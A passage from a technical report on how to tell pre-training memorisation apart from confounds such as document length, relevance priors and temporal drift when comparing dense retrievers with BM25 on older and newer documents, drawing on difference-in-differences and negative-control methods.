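Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues (2025), in *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?*, built a larger set, FutureQueryEval, with 148 queries and documents from after April 2025. They report that rerankers scored 5–15% lower on it than on established benchmarks and conclude that the models are sensitive to time. However, the older and newer queries are not matched in subject, difficulty or type of document, and the size of the drop depends on the older benchmark chosen.

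The table compares the nDCG@10 scores of BM25 and RankZephyr, one of the best rerankers on the new set. The BM25 scores on the older sets come from *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*, and the averages and leads were calculated for this report. In all three rows, RankZephyr reorders BM25's first 100 results.

| Test set | BM25 | RankZephyr | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC web search, average of 2019 and 2020 | 49.27 | 72.22 | 22.95 |
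| BEIR, average of eight sets | 43.42 | 50.23 | 6.81 |
| FutureQueryEval | 46.42 | 62.65 | 16.23 |

RankZephyr scores 13% lower on FutureQueryEval than on the TREC sets, and BM25 scores 6% lower. Compared with BEIR, RankZephyr scores 25% higher on FutureQueryEval and BM25 scores 7% higher. The old benchmarks differ from each other by more than any effect of newness that these figures could show, so the claim of a general drop over time seems unsupported.

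Some rerankers failed badly on the new queries. InRanker-3b scored 32.39, well below BM25, whose results it was meant to improve. The age of the documents does not explain this failure, because InRanker-3b also did worse than BM25 on Natural Questions, an older set of Google queries. There it ranked a passage with the answer first for 15.9% of questions, compared with 23.5% for BM25.

### Citation links in MUSES

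*MUSES* (Pandey, Kwon and Yu, 2026) uses a test with similar logic, although it does not split its data by document age. The retriever receives a researcher's past publications and has to find works that the researcher's next paper will cite, out of 2.33 million candidates. SPECTER2, an encoder for scientific papers, is trained on citation links to give nearby vectors to papers that cite one another, so it may have seen the links from the researcher's earlier papers. If it had memorised those links, it would find works that the researcher cites again more easily than works the researcher cites for the first time.

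The benchmark has three nested sets of targets. CiteNext contains every eligible work that the next paper cites. CiteNew leaves out works that the researcher had cited before, and CiteNew-Isolated also leaves out works that recent co-authors had cited. The score is Hit@100, the percentage of cases with at least one target in the top 100.

| Retriever | CiteNext | CiteNew | CiteNew-Isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
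| BM25 | 33.96 | 29.71 | 26.79 |
| SPECTER2 | 37.43 | 32.28 | 28.99 |
| GritLM-7B | 40.40 | 35.52 | 32.22 |
| Personalized PageRank | 46.25 | 37.18 | 31.05 |

From CiteNext to CiteNew-Isolated, scores fell by 21% for BM25, 23% for SPECTER2 and 20% for GritLM-7B. The systems start from similar scores, so whether the fall is measured in points, ratios or odds matters much less than it did for QUEST. Personalized PageRank, which has no pre-training, fell the most, by 33%. It ranks works by following citation links outwards from the researcher's own papers, and CiteNew removes the works that are only one link away. Part of every system's fall reflects the smaller number of targets, but the decline from CiteNext to CiteNew remains after correcting for this.

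Pandey and colleagues made two further checks for test citations that had leaked into the training data. In one, they compared the benchmark's links with the documented training data of SPECTER2 and found at most 4 of about 2.4 million, far too few to affect the results. This comparison covers only exact links, so the text of the papers may still have been in a pre-training corpus. The other encoders had no equivalent records to check.

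The other check used the original SPECTER encoder from 2020, which cannot have been trained on citations from the test period of 2021–2023. On an earlier version of the benchmark, its Hit@100 fell from 39.52 to 30.15 and then 25.72, losses of 24% and 35% from the starting value. SPECTER2 fell from 53.36 to 42.37 and then 36.60, losses of 21% and 31%. Over both steps, SPECTER lost a larger share of its score but fewer points (13.8 against 16.8), because it started lower. Neither encoder's decline was consistently larger, and SPECTER's results show that the decline can occur without leaked answers.

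Neither check rules out memorisation of earlier citations. The original SPECTER's training data could not have included the answers, but it could have included what the researchers cited before 2020, and those earlier citations are what separate CiteNext from CiteNew. The comparison of links covered only citations made by the next papers. The main evidence against memorisation of earlier citations is that BM25, which has no such memory, declined about as much.

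Pandey and colleagues caution that the BM25 result does not rule out effects of exposure on the trained retrievers. For example, exposure might raise a model's score on all three sets of targets by a similar amount. The model's decline would then look like BM25's, and comparing the declines would not reveal the effect.

### What a second encoder controls for

The SPECTER check points to a different kind of control for a test by date. Let A be a dual encoder whose corpus date falls between the older and newer documents, and let B be one whose corpus date is later than both groups. A can have seen only the older documents, while B can have seen all of them. The difference-in-differences is

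$$\big(A_{\text{old}}-A_{\text{new}}\big)-\big(B_{\text{old}}-B_{\text{new}}\big)$$

where each term is a recall. If the newer documents are harder for dual encoders in general, both gaps widen and the effect cancels, provided that it is equally large for A and B.

A comparison with BM25 cannot correct for differences between older and newer documents that affect only the encoders. If the newer documents more often give the decisive fact near the end, beyond the encoders' length limit, both encoders would miss it and BM25 would not. The encoders' lower scores on newer documents would then look like evidence that they had memorised the older ones.

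For example, suppose A's recall falls from 0.50 to 0.30 and BM25's from 0.40 to 0.32. A has then lost 0.12 more than BM25. If B's recall falls from 0.52 to 0.40, A has lost 0.08 more than B. The remaining 0.04 would come from a difficulty that dual encoders share and BM25 does not have.

In the QUEST test, B could have been a dual encoder built on a language model with a corpus date after 2022 and fine-tuned in the same way as the T5 retriever. If B's recall had fallen as steeply as T5's, lack of exposure probably would not have explained T5's fall.

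The second encoder, B, has probably seen the newer documents, but filters may have removed them from its corpus. B may also be a better model overall. If its recall on older documents is much higher than A's, points and ratios can again give different answers, as they did for SPECTER and SPECTER2. The two encoders should therefore match as closely as possible in size, architecture and fine-tuning.

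A corpus that contains a 2021 article usually contains other texts from 2021 with the same new names and events, which may also help B on the article. The formula above therefore measures exposure to the period, not only memorisation of the document.

### Image retrieval with different data dates

*TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023) compared encoders whose training data had different dates, then checked the result with models trained without the test items. CLIP is a dual encoder for images and captions, so it can retrieve an image from a caption or a caption from an image. BM25 cannot serve as a baseline because it cannot compare words with pixels.

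The test pairs come from the Common Crawl web archive, and each is dated by the first crawl in which it appeared. For each year, Garg and colleagues drew samples of 4,000 pairs and measured recall@1, here the share of searches that rank the right answer first. They compared OpenAI's CLIP models, trained on data up to 2020, with OpenCLIP models, trained on data up to 2022.

On pairs from 2021–2022, the OpenAI models lost about 8% relative to the newer OpenCLIP models, which did about as well on recent pairs as on those from 2014–2016. On standard tests with altered or unusual images, the OpenAI models were slightly more robust than the OpenCLIP models, so they are not weaker on unfamiliar data in general.

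The loss also depended on the subject. It was larger for captions that mention COVID-19 and small for images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, even new ones. If the OpenAI models had done worse mainly because they had not seen the particular pairs, they should have done similarly badly on recent Flickr photos. The pattern fits temporal drift better, since the models had little or no data about a pandemic that began just before their training data ended.

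The OpenCLIP models might still have had an unfair advantage, because much of their training data came from the same web archive as the test pairs. Garg and colleagues therefore trained new models on data from which they had removed the test pairs, and saw the same trend. This suggests that the newer models succeed on recent pairs mostly by generalising from other data of the same period. Memorised pairs could still contribute a little, because the removal may have missed near-copies with slightly different captions and the paper shows the result only as a graph.

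The same study includes models that Garg and colleagues trained in yearly steps. In one of the largest runs, recall@1 averaged 68.5% on pairs from the latest year in the training data and 57.1% on pairs from later years. These models had also seen none of the test pairs, so memorisation of those pairs cannot explain the 11-point gap. Missing knowledge of the later years does not account for the whole gap either. The average for later years gives more weight to models from the early steps, which had received less training, and the later pairs may be harder.

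The final date of a training corpus can also overstate a model's exposure to recent material. Garg and colleagues found that models trained on data running to 2022 did worse on pairs from 2021–2022 when their developers had used an existing CLIP model to select the data. The selection had discarded a larger share of recent pairs than of older ones. Anyone who uses a second encoder as a control therefore needs to know how much of its training data comes from each year.

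## What a BM25 baseline can cancel, with document length as the example

BM25 cannot memorise a document, so a researcher can subtract its old-new gap from the dual encoder's and attribute the remainder to memorisation. This is valid only if the other advantages of older articles help both systems equally. Document length is a good case for checking this because Malaviya and colleagues suggested it as a cause of the QUEST gap, its effect on BM25 follows from the formula, and two sets of experiments have measured its effect on dual encoders.

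### The subtraction and its assumption

Let R be recall, and let R* be the recall that the dual encoder (DE) would have reached on the older articles if its pre-training corpus had not contained them. The difference-in-differences is the dual encoder's old-new gap minus BM25's, and it splits into two parts:

$$\big(R^{\text{DE}}_{\text{old}}-R^{\text{DE}}_{\text{new}}\big)-\big(R^{\text{BM25}}_{\text{old}}-R^{\text{BM25}}_{\text{new}}\big)=\underbrace{R^{\text{DE}}_{\text{old}}-R^{*}_{\text{old}}}_{\text{memorisation}}+\underbrace{\big(R^{*}_{\text{old}}-R^{\text{DE}}_{\text{new}}\big)-\big(R^{\text{BM25}}_{\text{old}}-R^{\text{BM25}}_{\text{new}}\big)}_{\text{error}}$$

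The error is zero if both systems would have shown the same gap without exposure. Economists call this assumption "parallel trends", because they mostly use the method to compare groups over time, such as workers in states that did and did not raise the minimum wage.

In the earlier example, a dual encoder has a gap of 0.30, of which 0.08 comes from memorisation. If BM25's gap is 0.22, subtracting it gives 0.08, which is correct. If BM25's gap is 0.12, the result is 0.18, more than twice the true value. If BM25's gap is 0.30, the result is zero and the test misses the memorisation. We cannot tell from the four measured recalls which of these has happened.

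### BM25 as a negative control

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they study a treatment that people choose for themselves. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) describes a study of influenza vaccination in the elderly. Vaccinated people had a lower risk of hospital admission for influenza after the influenza season (risk ratio 0.82), but they also had a lower risk of admission for injuries (risk ratio 0.83). A vaccine does not prevent injuries, so the researchers took the second figure as a sign of bias. People who get vaccinated probably look after their health in other ways too.

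Injury admissions are a negative control outcome in this study, an outcome that the exposure cannot affect. BM25's recall has the same role in a test by date. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) says that the exposure must have no causal effect on a valid negative control, and that the control must share the sources of bias that affect the outcome of interest. BM25 meets the first condition by construction, but whether it meets the second depends on the documents.

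Sharing the sources of bias is enough for detecting a problem, but subtraction requires more. In *Negative controls* (2023), Penning de Vries and Groenwold call the additional requirement additive equi-confounding: the confounds must change both outcomes by the same total amount. An example in their paper shows what happens when they don't. Adapted to retrieval, and assuming that the effects of the confounds add up, it gives

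$$\text{error}=\sum_j (a_j-b_j)\,\Delta_j$$

where Δ_j is the average difference between older and newer articles in confound j, a_j is the effect of one unit of that confound on the dual encoder's recall, and b_j is its effect on BM25's. For length in QUEST, Δ is 318.5 words. If 100 extra words raised BM25's recall by 0.03 and the dual encoder's by only 0.01, length alone would make the difference-in-differences too low by 0.064.

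The errors from different confounds only have to sum to zero. Penning de Vries and Groenwold count this as an advantage of the method, since one error may offset another. But a researcher can't confirm from the recall figures that the errors cancel. It is safer to consider whether each confound affects one system more than the other.

### Why the choice of scale matters

The assumption can hold for ratios of recall but fail for absolute differences, or the reverse. Suppose that there is no memorisation and that newer articles are harder to find, so that each system's recall falls by half. BM25 drops from 0.20 to 0.10 and the dual encoder from 0.50 to 0.25. The ratios of older to newer recall are equal, so comparing them correctly gives no sign of memorisation. But the dual encoder's absolute drop is 0.15 larger than BM25's, which would wrongly suggest memorisation. Now suppose instead that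 both systems lose 0.10, so that the dual encoder drops from 0.50 to 0.40. Comparing the absolute drops now correctly gives no sign of memorisation. But the ratios are 2 for BM25 and 1.25 for the dual encoder, which would wrongly suggest that exposure made the older articles harder to find.

Whether to compare the systems by ratios or by points depends on how the confound works. If half of the newer articles leave out the fact a query is about, and neither system can find an article without it, recall halves for both systems and ratios are the right comparison. If the older group has an extra tenth of very easy articles that both systems always find, and the newer group has articles that neither finds in their place, recall is 0.10 lower on the newer group for both systems and the difference in points is the right comparison.

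The effect of length is less simple, because length moves each article's score up or down. The effect on recall then depends on how many relevant articles score close to the cutoff for the top 100. Odds would be the right scale if the relevant articles' scores followed a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, and if length shifted them by the same amount, relative to their spread, in both systems. Neither condition follows from how the two systems work.

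Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, worked out when the choice of scale makes no difference. There are three cases. The treated and untreated groups may be alike, as in a randomised trial, or outcomes without treatment may stay the same over time. The third case is essentially a mix, in which the first condition holds for some of the population and the second holds for the rest. Outside these cases, they advise researchers to justify the scale they use. A review of the field, *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), also notes that the right scale is often not obvious.

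Roth and Sant'Anna's theorem concerns rescaling each individual outcome, such as taking the logarithm of every worker's wage. Whether a retriever found a particular article is a yes-or-no outcome, and they show that rescaling such outcomes makes no difference, because it only relabels two values. The conflict in QUEST arises later, when a researcher takes ratios or odds of average recalls. The condition is stricter for averages, where two gaps are equal on every scale only if both are zero or both run between the same two values, because a change of scale can stretch any part of the range from 0 to 1 and leave the rest unchanged.

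The QUEST figures fit neither description. BM25 has a gap, and the dual encoder's recall was more than three times BM25's even on the newer articles, which T5 cannot have memorised in pre-training. The dual encoder's fall could therefore look larger than BM25's in points, smaller as a ratio and about equal in odds.

### How length changes a BM25 score

Another common setting for BM25, besides the k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4 used earlier, is k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75. The QUEST paper does not state which values it used. The weights below assume an average document length of 452.2 words, as in the QUEST collection. They are the weights of a query word, before multiplication by its IDF, in articles of the two average lengths that Malaviya and colleagues report.

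| Mentions of the word | Newer article (441.2 words) | Older article (759.7 words) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 1.37 |

For the same number of mentions, BM25 always scores the longer article lower, and a single mention loses 23% of its weight. If the extra 318 words were irrelevant to the query, length would put older articles at a disadvantage and could not explain why BM25 found them more easily.

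But longer articles usually mention a word more often. The older article is 1.72 times as long as the newer one, and it needs about 1.5 mentions to match one mention in the newer article. If mentions increased in proportion to length, the older article would have a weight of 1.07, slightly above the newer article's 1.01. The formula removes this advantage completely only when b is 1. With k₁ at 0.9 and b at 0.4, the weights would be 1.14 for the older article and 1.00 for the newer one, so the size of BM25's length effect depends on settings the experimenter chooses.

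Longer articles also contain more of the query's distinct words, and this probably matters more. A missing word adds nothing to the score, however rare it is. If two query words have equal IDF, an older article that mentions each once scores 2 × 0.78 = 1.56, whereas a newer article that mentions one twice and omits the other scores 1.38.

To illustrate the size of this effect, suppose a query word is equally likely to occur anywhere in a relevant article, and that 60% of 441-word articles contain it. Then about 79% of 760-word articles would contain it. For two such words that occur independently, the share of articles containing both would rise from 36% to 63%. Older and newer articles compete in one list, so they need the same score to enter the top 100, and more of the older articles would reach it.

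Real articles do not spread their words this evenly. An article of any length on a novel tends to give the author's nationality and the year in its opening sentence, so extra length does little to help it match a query about 2004 German novels. Length helps more with a query about novels set in Iceland, because the setting may come up only in the plot summary. Lists of the countries where a plant grows can also make an article both longer and easier to match. Overall, greater length probably helps BM25 on QUEST, but this is a judgement about Wikipedia articles and does not follow from the formula alone.

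### The 512-token limit

The QUEST dual encoder is limited to 512 tokens, which is about 390 English words at roughly 1.3 tokens per word. It would cover about half of a 760-word article and nearly nine-tenths of a 441-word one. BM25 covers both in full.

Truncation removes most of the difference in length between these two articles. Both fill the 512-token window, so the encoder receives the same amount of text from articles of average length in either group. Only BM25 can use the older article's remaining 370 words. Input length differs only for articles shorter than the window. How many of those each group contains cannot be determined from the averages, and the newer group could have many more.

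The cut certainly removes some relevant text, because 6.8% of the articles with sufficient evidence in the hand-checked errors had that evidence beyond the cut. Only articles longer than the window can be affected, and those are more likely to be old. Suppose the evidence was beyond the cut in 7% of older articles and no newer ones, and the encoder missed every affected article. Its recall on older articles, which was 0.466, would then have been about 0.50 with the full text. The true loss is probably smaller, because articles with late evidence will be more common among errors than in a random sample.

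Malaviya and colleagues also tried splitting each article into overlapping pieces of 512 tokens and combining the scores of the pieces. This covered the whole article but did worse in preliminary experiments. They give no figures or explanation. It may have done worse because each extra piece gives a long irrelevant article another chance of a false match.

### Longer passages and fixed-size vectors

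Within the window, length can still lower a dual encoder's accuracy, because the vector has the same size for 50 words as for 400. Luan and colleagues analysed this by compressing word-count vectors at random and asking when the compressed vectors would still rank documents correctly. For the simplest scoring rule, which counts the query words that a document contains, they prove that a vector of k numbers is sufficient if

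$$k\ge 24\,L_Q\,L_D\,\ln\frac{4}{\beta}$$

Here L_Q is the number of different words in the query, L_D is the number of different words in the longest document, and β is the accepted chance of putting a given pair of documents in the wrong order. If documents contain twice as many different words, the guaranteed size doubles. BM25 scores are harder to analyse, but the size needed also grew with document length in an experiment that used them.

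The formula gives a vector size that is always enough, but smaller vectors may also work. Luan and colleagues add that trained encoders could need much smaller vectors than random compression does, and that matching by meaning may matter more than matching words precisely, so they tested trained encoders too.

For their main test, they cut Wikipedia into passages of at most 50, 100, 200 or 400 tokens and built a collection of three million passages for each limit. Each query was a string of 5 to 25 words copied from a passage, and the task was to find that passage. To make the task harder, they added artificial passages that contained most of the query but differed from it by one or two tokens. The encoders used the language model BERT. The scores are MRR@10, out of 100.

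| Retriever | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 92.1 | 88.6 | 84.6 | 81.8 |
| Dual encoder, 768 numbers per passage | 90.2 | 85.6 | 72.9 | 63.0 |
| Dual encoder, 32 numbers per passage | 70.1 | 53.2 | 34.0 | 27.6 |
| Eight vectors of 768 numbers per passage | 96.8 | 96.1 | 91.1 | 85.2 |

BM25's score fell 10.3 points from the shortest passages to the longest, while the 768-dimensional dual encoder's fell 27.2. They started with almost the same score, so the choice of scale hardly affects the comparison. The system with eight vectors per passage lost 11.6 points, about as much as BM25, which suggests that the limited capacity of a single vector caused much of the dual encoder's loss.

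These results test the parallel-gap assumption directly. Passages of every length come from the same encyclopedia, so exposure should be about equal across lengths and, under the assumption, the losses should be equal too. If a researcher used the 400-token passages as the older documents and the 50-token passages as the newer ones, the difference-in-differences would be −16.9 points. Memorisation would have to raise the estimate by more than 16.9 points to make it positive.

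The test exaggerates the problem for QUEST because it rewards exact word matching, which favours BM25, and because the competing passages get longer along with the right one, whereas in QUEST long and short articles compete in one list. Luan and colleagues also tested real questions typed into Google, letting each system return about 400 tokens, as eight short passages or one long one. The 768-number dual encoder found an answer for 44.2% of questions with 50-token passages and 32.2% with 400-token passages, though it still beat BM25 on passages longer than 50 tokens. Adding BM25's scores to those of the eight-vector system improved results by 3.7 points on the shortest passages and 8.5 on the longest. Exact word matching therefore becomes more useful as passages get longer, even for real questions.

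### Short documents with the same evidence

Luan and colleagues changed the length of every passage in the collection. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) instead compared a long and a short document with the same evidence for the same question. They started from Wikipedia texts in which annotators had marked individual facts, and turned the facts into questions such as "What series is Lost Verizon part of?" The short document was the single sentence stating that "Lost Verizon" is an episode of *The Simpsons*. The long document was that sentence followed by the rest of the text, without any other sentence that mentioned the episode's name or the answer.

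The comparison covered 250 questions and six dual encoders, including Contriever and Dragon+. Every encoder scored the short version higher on average, and the difference was significant each time in a paired t-test, which compares the two scores question by question. A t-test measures how large the average difference is relative to its variation. It doesn't measure the effect on recall, because a consistent loss of score might move a document down by two places or by two thousand.

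Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that unrelated text dilutes the evidence in the vector. This explanation fits the QUEST encoder, which averages its outputs over all tokens. For films and books, QUEST annotators marked an average of 33.2 words per answer as evidence, which would be a third of a 100-word article but only about 8% of a full window. The comparison is rough because each token's output already reflects the text around it. Text beyond the window causes no further dilution, so the evidence in an older article of 760 words and a newer one of 441 words would be diluted about equally.

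The scores of all six encoders also fell when the researchers moved the answer sentence from the beginning of the document towards the end. Earlier, they had examined 60 retrieval failures and found that 33 involved long documents. A more extreme test compared two documents. One was short and repeated the name from the question without giving the answer. The other had the answer sentence in the middle of eight sentences from an unrelated text. The six encoders scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 2.4% of cases. Evidence in real Wikipedia articles is rarely surrounded by sentences on a different subject, so these percentages are weak evidence of how large the effect is in QUEST.

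The experiments did not include BM25, which would also score the short documents higher. The added sentences never repeat the name in the question, so their main effect on a BM25 score is a length penalty. With the settings used above, one mention has a weight of 1.64 in a 20-word document and 1.30 in a 200-word one. The brevity test therefore shows that dual encoders score a document lower when irrelevant text is added, but not that their scores fall more than BM25's. The results of Luan and colleagues are better evidence for that comparison.

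Fayyaz and colleagues also found that scores rose when a document repeated the name in the question. As in BM25, more mentions raise the score and greater length lowers it. This finding applies only partly to QUEST, because QUEST queries describe a category without naming the target article.

### Which way length could bias the comparison

In QUEST, greater length probably helps BM25 more than the dual encoder. BM25 can match words anywhere in a long article, while the dual encoder compresses the first 512 tokens into one vector and ignores the rest. Older articles are longer, so length should widen BM25's old-new gap more than the dual encoder's. Subtracting BM25's gap would then underestimate memorisation. For example, if length added 0.08 to BM25's gap and 0.02 to the dual encoder's, the estimate would be zero even if memorisation had added 0.06 to the dual encoder's gap.

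The direction could reverse if the newer group contains many very short articles. A 100-word article leaves out many facts that a 390-word one would include, and both fit in the window. A dual encoder can match the query to a fact in the extra text even when the wording differs, so within the window it might gain more from length than BM25 does. Counting the articles below 512 tokens in each group would show how much this matters.

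The 0.162 from the QUEST figures may be too high because it compares the systems in points, which overstates the difference when both lose the same fraction of their hits. It may also be too low because of document length, and the paper doesn't show which error is larger.

### When BM25 is still informative

Bots and colleagues recommend deciding before the analysis how similar the confounding must be, for example whether it must have the same size in both outcomes or only the same direction. For BM25, this depends on how the researcher uses it. If it serves as a warning, it only has to respond to the confounds in the same direction as the dual encoder. A large BM25 gap then means that the dual encoder's raw gap is a poor measure of memorisation, even if length affects the two systems unequally. The QUEST appendix used BM25 this way.

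A BM25 gap of zero does not rule out confounding. Penning de Vries and Groenwold point out that opposing biases can cancel in a negative control and hide real confounding. Document length affects BM25 scores in two opposing ways, since each mention counts for less in a longer article but the number of matching words goes up. A real gap can also go undetected in a small sample.

If the two systems have the same recall on older articles and the dual encoder's recall falls clearly further on newer ones, length is an unlikely explanation, because it should mostly have made BM25's recall fall further. Memorisation becomes more plausible, as does any confound that affects only the dual encoder. If the dual encoder's recall falls no further than BM25's, memorisation may still have occurred, because length could have hidden its effect. Similar falls are therefore weaker evidence against memorisation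 than a larger fall in the dual encoder is for it. Comparing articles of equal length would remove much of this asymmetry.

A researcher can also check the assumption on the newer articles, since the dual encoder cannot have memorised any of them in pre-training. The researcher splits them by length and measures how much recall differs between long and short articles in each system. If the differences are unequal, the researcher could apply a correction based on a method that Shi and colleagues describe. This would multiply BM25's gap in recall between older and newer articles by the ratio of the dual encoder's length difference to BM25's, before subtracting it from the dual encoder's gap. Shi and colleagues estimate the ratio with a second negative control, but for length it could be estimated from the newer articles.

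Suppose that, among newer articles, BM25's recall is 0.10 higher for longer ones and the dual encoder's is 0.04 higher, so length affects the dual encoder 0.4 times as much. If the recall gap between old and new articles is 0.30 for the dual encoder and 0.20 for BM25, plain subtraction gives 0.10, while scaling BM25's gap by 0.4 first gives 0.30 − 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.22. This correction assumes that length causes all of BM25's gap and that its effects on recall are additive. It also needs a reliable estimate of how length affects BM25's recall, which would be hard to get from QUEST, where BM25 found very few of the newer articles.

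## Other ways in which newer documents differ

Scaling BM25's gap between older and newer articles by the effect of length works only if there are no other confounds, and there probably are. Newer articles may cover more obscure subjects, or use names that did not exist when the language model's pre-training ended. Some of these differences hardly affect BM25, so subtracting its gap would not remove their effects.

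### Prominence and document type

Annotators judge only a small part of a collection, and the documents they mark as relevant are not a random sample of it. Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, tested whether dual encoders learn a relevance prior, which is the probability, estimated from the document alone, that annotators would label it relevant. An encoder that has learned such a prior will rank some kinds of document higher whatever the query.

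Valentini and colleagues' first experiment used an artificial prior. The training data consisted of 1,000 questions from Stack Exchange forums, each with a relevant answer, and about 200,000 other documents of similar topic and length. In one version, they put the string "[X]" at the start of every relevant document and no others. In another, they marked 90% of the relevant documents and 10% of the others. In a third, they marked half of each group, so that the string carried no information. They fine-tuned two small encoders on each version, then tested them on new queries for which half of the relevant documents were marked.

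Encoders fine-tuned on the two biased versions had more trouble finding relevant documents that lacked the mark, and the difference grew with the strength of the bias. The mark made no difference for BM25 or for encoders fine-tuned on the balanced version. Because the mark is a meaningless string and the researchers chose which documents got it, this is good causal evidence that fine-tuning can teach an encoder to favour a type of document without any memorisation during pre-training.

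Real documents carry no such mark, so Valentini and colleagues looked for a prior in the vectors of BGE, a general-purpose embedding model whose fine-tuning data are public. They trained a simple classifier:

$$\hat{P}(R=1\mid d)=\sigma\big(w^{\top}\phi(d)+b\big)$$

Here φ(d) is BGE's vector for document d, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights w and b come from fitting the classifier to separate relevant documents from hard negatives, which are wrong answers that resemble right ones, in BGE's fine-tuning data. The classifier never receives a query, so it should do no better than chance on new documents unless relevant documents have something in common.

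The classifier did much better than chance on Wikipedia. Given one relevant and one unjudged document, it scored the relevant one higher about 93% of the time on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. The figure was 84% on MIRACL, which uses Wikipedia paragraphs, and 76% on Natural Questions. It was only 55% on the Stack Exchange answers, and close to chance on two scientific and medical sets. A language model that compared the two groups in FEVER described the relevant documents as thorough summaries of well-known subjects and the unjudged ones as short stubs on niche subjects. The FEVER claims came from heavily visited articles, which would explain the pattern.

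Fine-tuning accounts for only part of this signal. When Valentini and colleagues repeated the test with vectors from Mistral-7B, the language model BGE is built on, the classifier could still partly tell the groups apart. BGE's vectors gave better results on eight of ten datasets, and on five of these the confidence intervals did not overlap.

### The matched-pair test

A learned prior matters for a date-based test if it makes relevant documents harder to find. On most benchmarks, BGE and two other embedding models ranked relevant documents higher when those documents had a higher prior, while BM25 showed no consistent pattern. But documents with a high prior also tend to be longer, so length could explain this result.

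To control for other differences, Valentini and colleagues matched 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs from the top tenth of the prior with similar paragraphs from the bottom tenth. They matched on ten features, including length, word rarity, the density of names and how well Mistral-7B could predict the text. One pair matched a paragraph on the National Railway Museum in York, with 106 content words, to one on a historic shop building in New Providence, Iowa, with 104. A language model then generated four queries for each paragraph. The neural retrievers found the high-prior paragraphs substantially more easily, and the gap was considerably smaller for BM25. The paper shows the sizes of these gaps only in a graph.

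The documents in a pair can still differ in how specific their queries are, even though their features are matched. One of the queries for the museum contains its name and city, while those for the shop mention only a fire and a town in Iowa. But a name in the query would also help BM25, so more specific queries are unlikely to explain why BM25's gap was so much smaller.

Pre-training is harder to rule out. The York museum presumably appears in many more of a language model's pre-training texts than the shop does, and the additional information about it may help the encoder. Matching paragraphs on how well Mistral-7B predicts them partly controls for memorised wording, but not for facts about the subject. Valentini and colleagues describe the results on real benchmarks as suggestive and do not claim to have shown a causal effect there.

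They also did not compare documents by date. Newer Wikipedia articles are probably more obscure on average, with exceptions such as successful new films, since editors covered most famous subjects in the early years, and the newer articles in QUEST are much shorter. Suppose that 20% of the older articles and 60% of the newer ones have a low prior, and that a low prior lowers recall by 0.10 for the dual encoder and by 0.02 for BM25. Without any memorisation, the old-new gap would be 0.04 for the dual encoder and 0.008 for BM25. Subtracting the BM25 gap from the dual encoder's would leave 0.032, which would be mistaken for memorisation.

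The QUEST retriever may have been less prone to this than BGE. The wrong answers used in its fine-tuning were right answers to other queries, so a general preference for relevant-looking documents would not have reduced the loss. In the "[X]" experiment, each query also had seven wrong answers of its own, most of them without the mark, so such a preference did reduce the loss. BGE's fine-tuning data also includes mined wrong answers of this kind.

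A second encoder is a better control for relevance priors than BM25. If two encoders score obscure articles lower by similar amounts, most of that penalty cancels when their scores are compared. Valentini and colleagues found correlations between 0.49 and 0.69 among the priors of BGE, NV-Embed and GTE, three embedding models that share much of their fine-tuning data.

### Temporal drift

Temporal drift is change over time in vocabulary, subjects and style. It can make a language model perform worse on newer text even if the model has memorised none of the older text. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the effect by keeping the test documents fixed and changing the period of the training data.

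Lazaridou and colleagues compared two models on 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019. One model was trained on text up to September 2017. The other was trained on the same amount of text, but its data ran to the end of 2019 and left out the test documents. The comparison used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

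| Test documents from 2018–2019 | Model trained up to September 2017 | Model trained on text up to 2019 | Increase for the older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news | 22.45 | 21.11 | 6.3% |
| CustomNews (a larger news collection) | 21.33 | 18.38 | 16.0% |
| Scientific abstracts | 23.07 | 21.38 | 7.9% |

Neither model had trained on the test documents, so memorising them cannot explain the difference. Both models were also tested on the same documents, which removes confounds such as length. Lazaridou and colleagues warn against comparing one model's raw scores from month to month, because some months have longer documents, which raise perplexity.

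A test by date compares a model's performance on older and newer documents. Even if the developers had removed every older test document from the corpus, the model would still have been trained on other texts that mention the names and events of that period. Its advantage on the older documents would therefore shrink but not disappear. The remaining advantage would be due to drift, which is a confound.

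The older model's disadvantage grew as documents got further from its training period, and it grew faster in politics and sport than in lifestyle topics. It was largest for proper nouns and numbers. Lazaridou and colleagues also identified 287 words that had become much more common since the training period, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning in England. The older model's perplexity on these words was 110 in the WMT news, compared with 22 for all words.

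The first time such a word appeared in an article, perplexity was 695. The second time, it was 76 if the first mention was still in the model's context, because the model could copy the word. A dual encoder cannot copy a word from the document to the query, since it processes them separately. It has to represent the unfamiliar word suitably in both, using only the surrounding text and the pieces of the word. BM25 only needs the same word to occur in both, and a new word that few documents contain has a high IDF. Drift should therefore hurt the dual encoder more than BM25, and a difference-in-differences would count the excess as memorisation.

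The effect of vocabulary drift depends on the collection. A new article about an orchid uses much the same words as an old one, but an article about a 2021 film may contain many new names. QUEST queries mostly combine familiar words, so drift is probably milder there than in news.

Model size might help distinguish drift from memorisation. Lazaridou and colleagues found that larger models deteriorated over time just as smaller ones did. If the same holds for recall, drift alone would not explain a wider gap between old and new documents for T5-Large than for T5-Base.

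### Drift in retrievers

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval*, trained retrievers on Wikipedia copies from different years. They started from Contriever, a dual encoder with 110 million parameters, and removed documents relevant to the test questions from the training data. On news questions from December 2023, the retriever trained on the 2018 copy scored an nDCG@5 of 21.5 out of 100, compared with 23.9 for the 2021 copy, 27.8 for 2022 and 42.5 for 2023.

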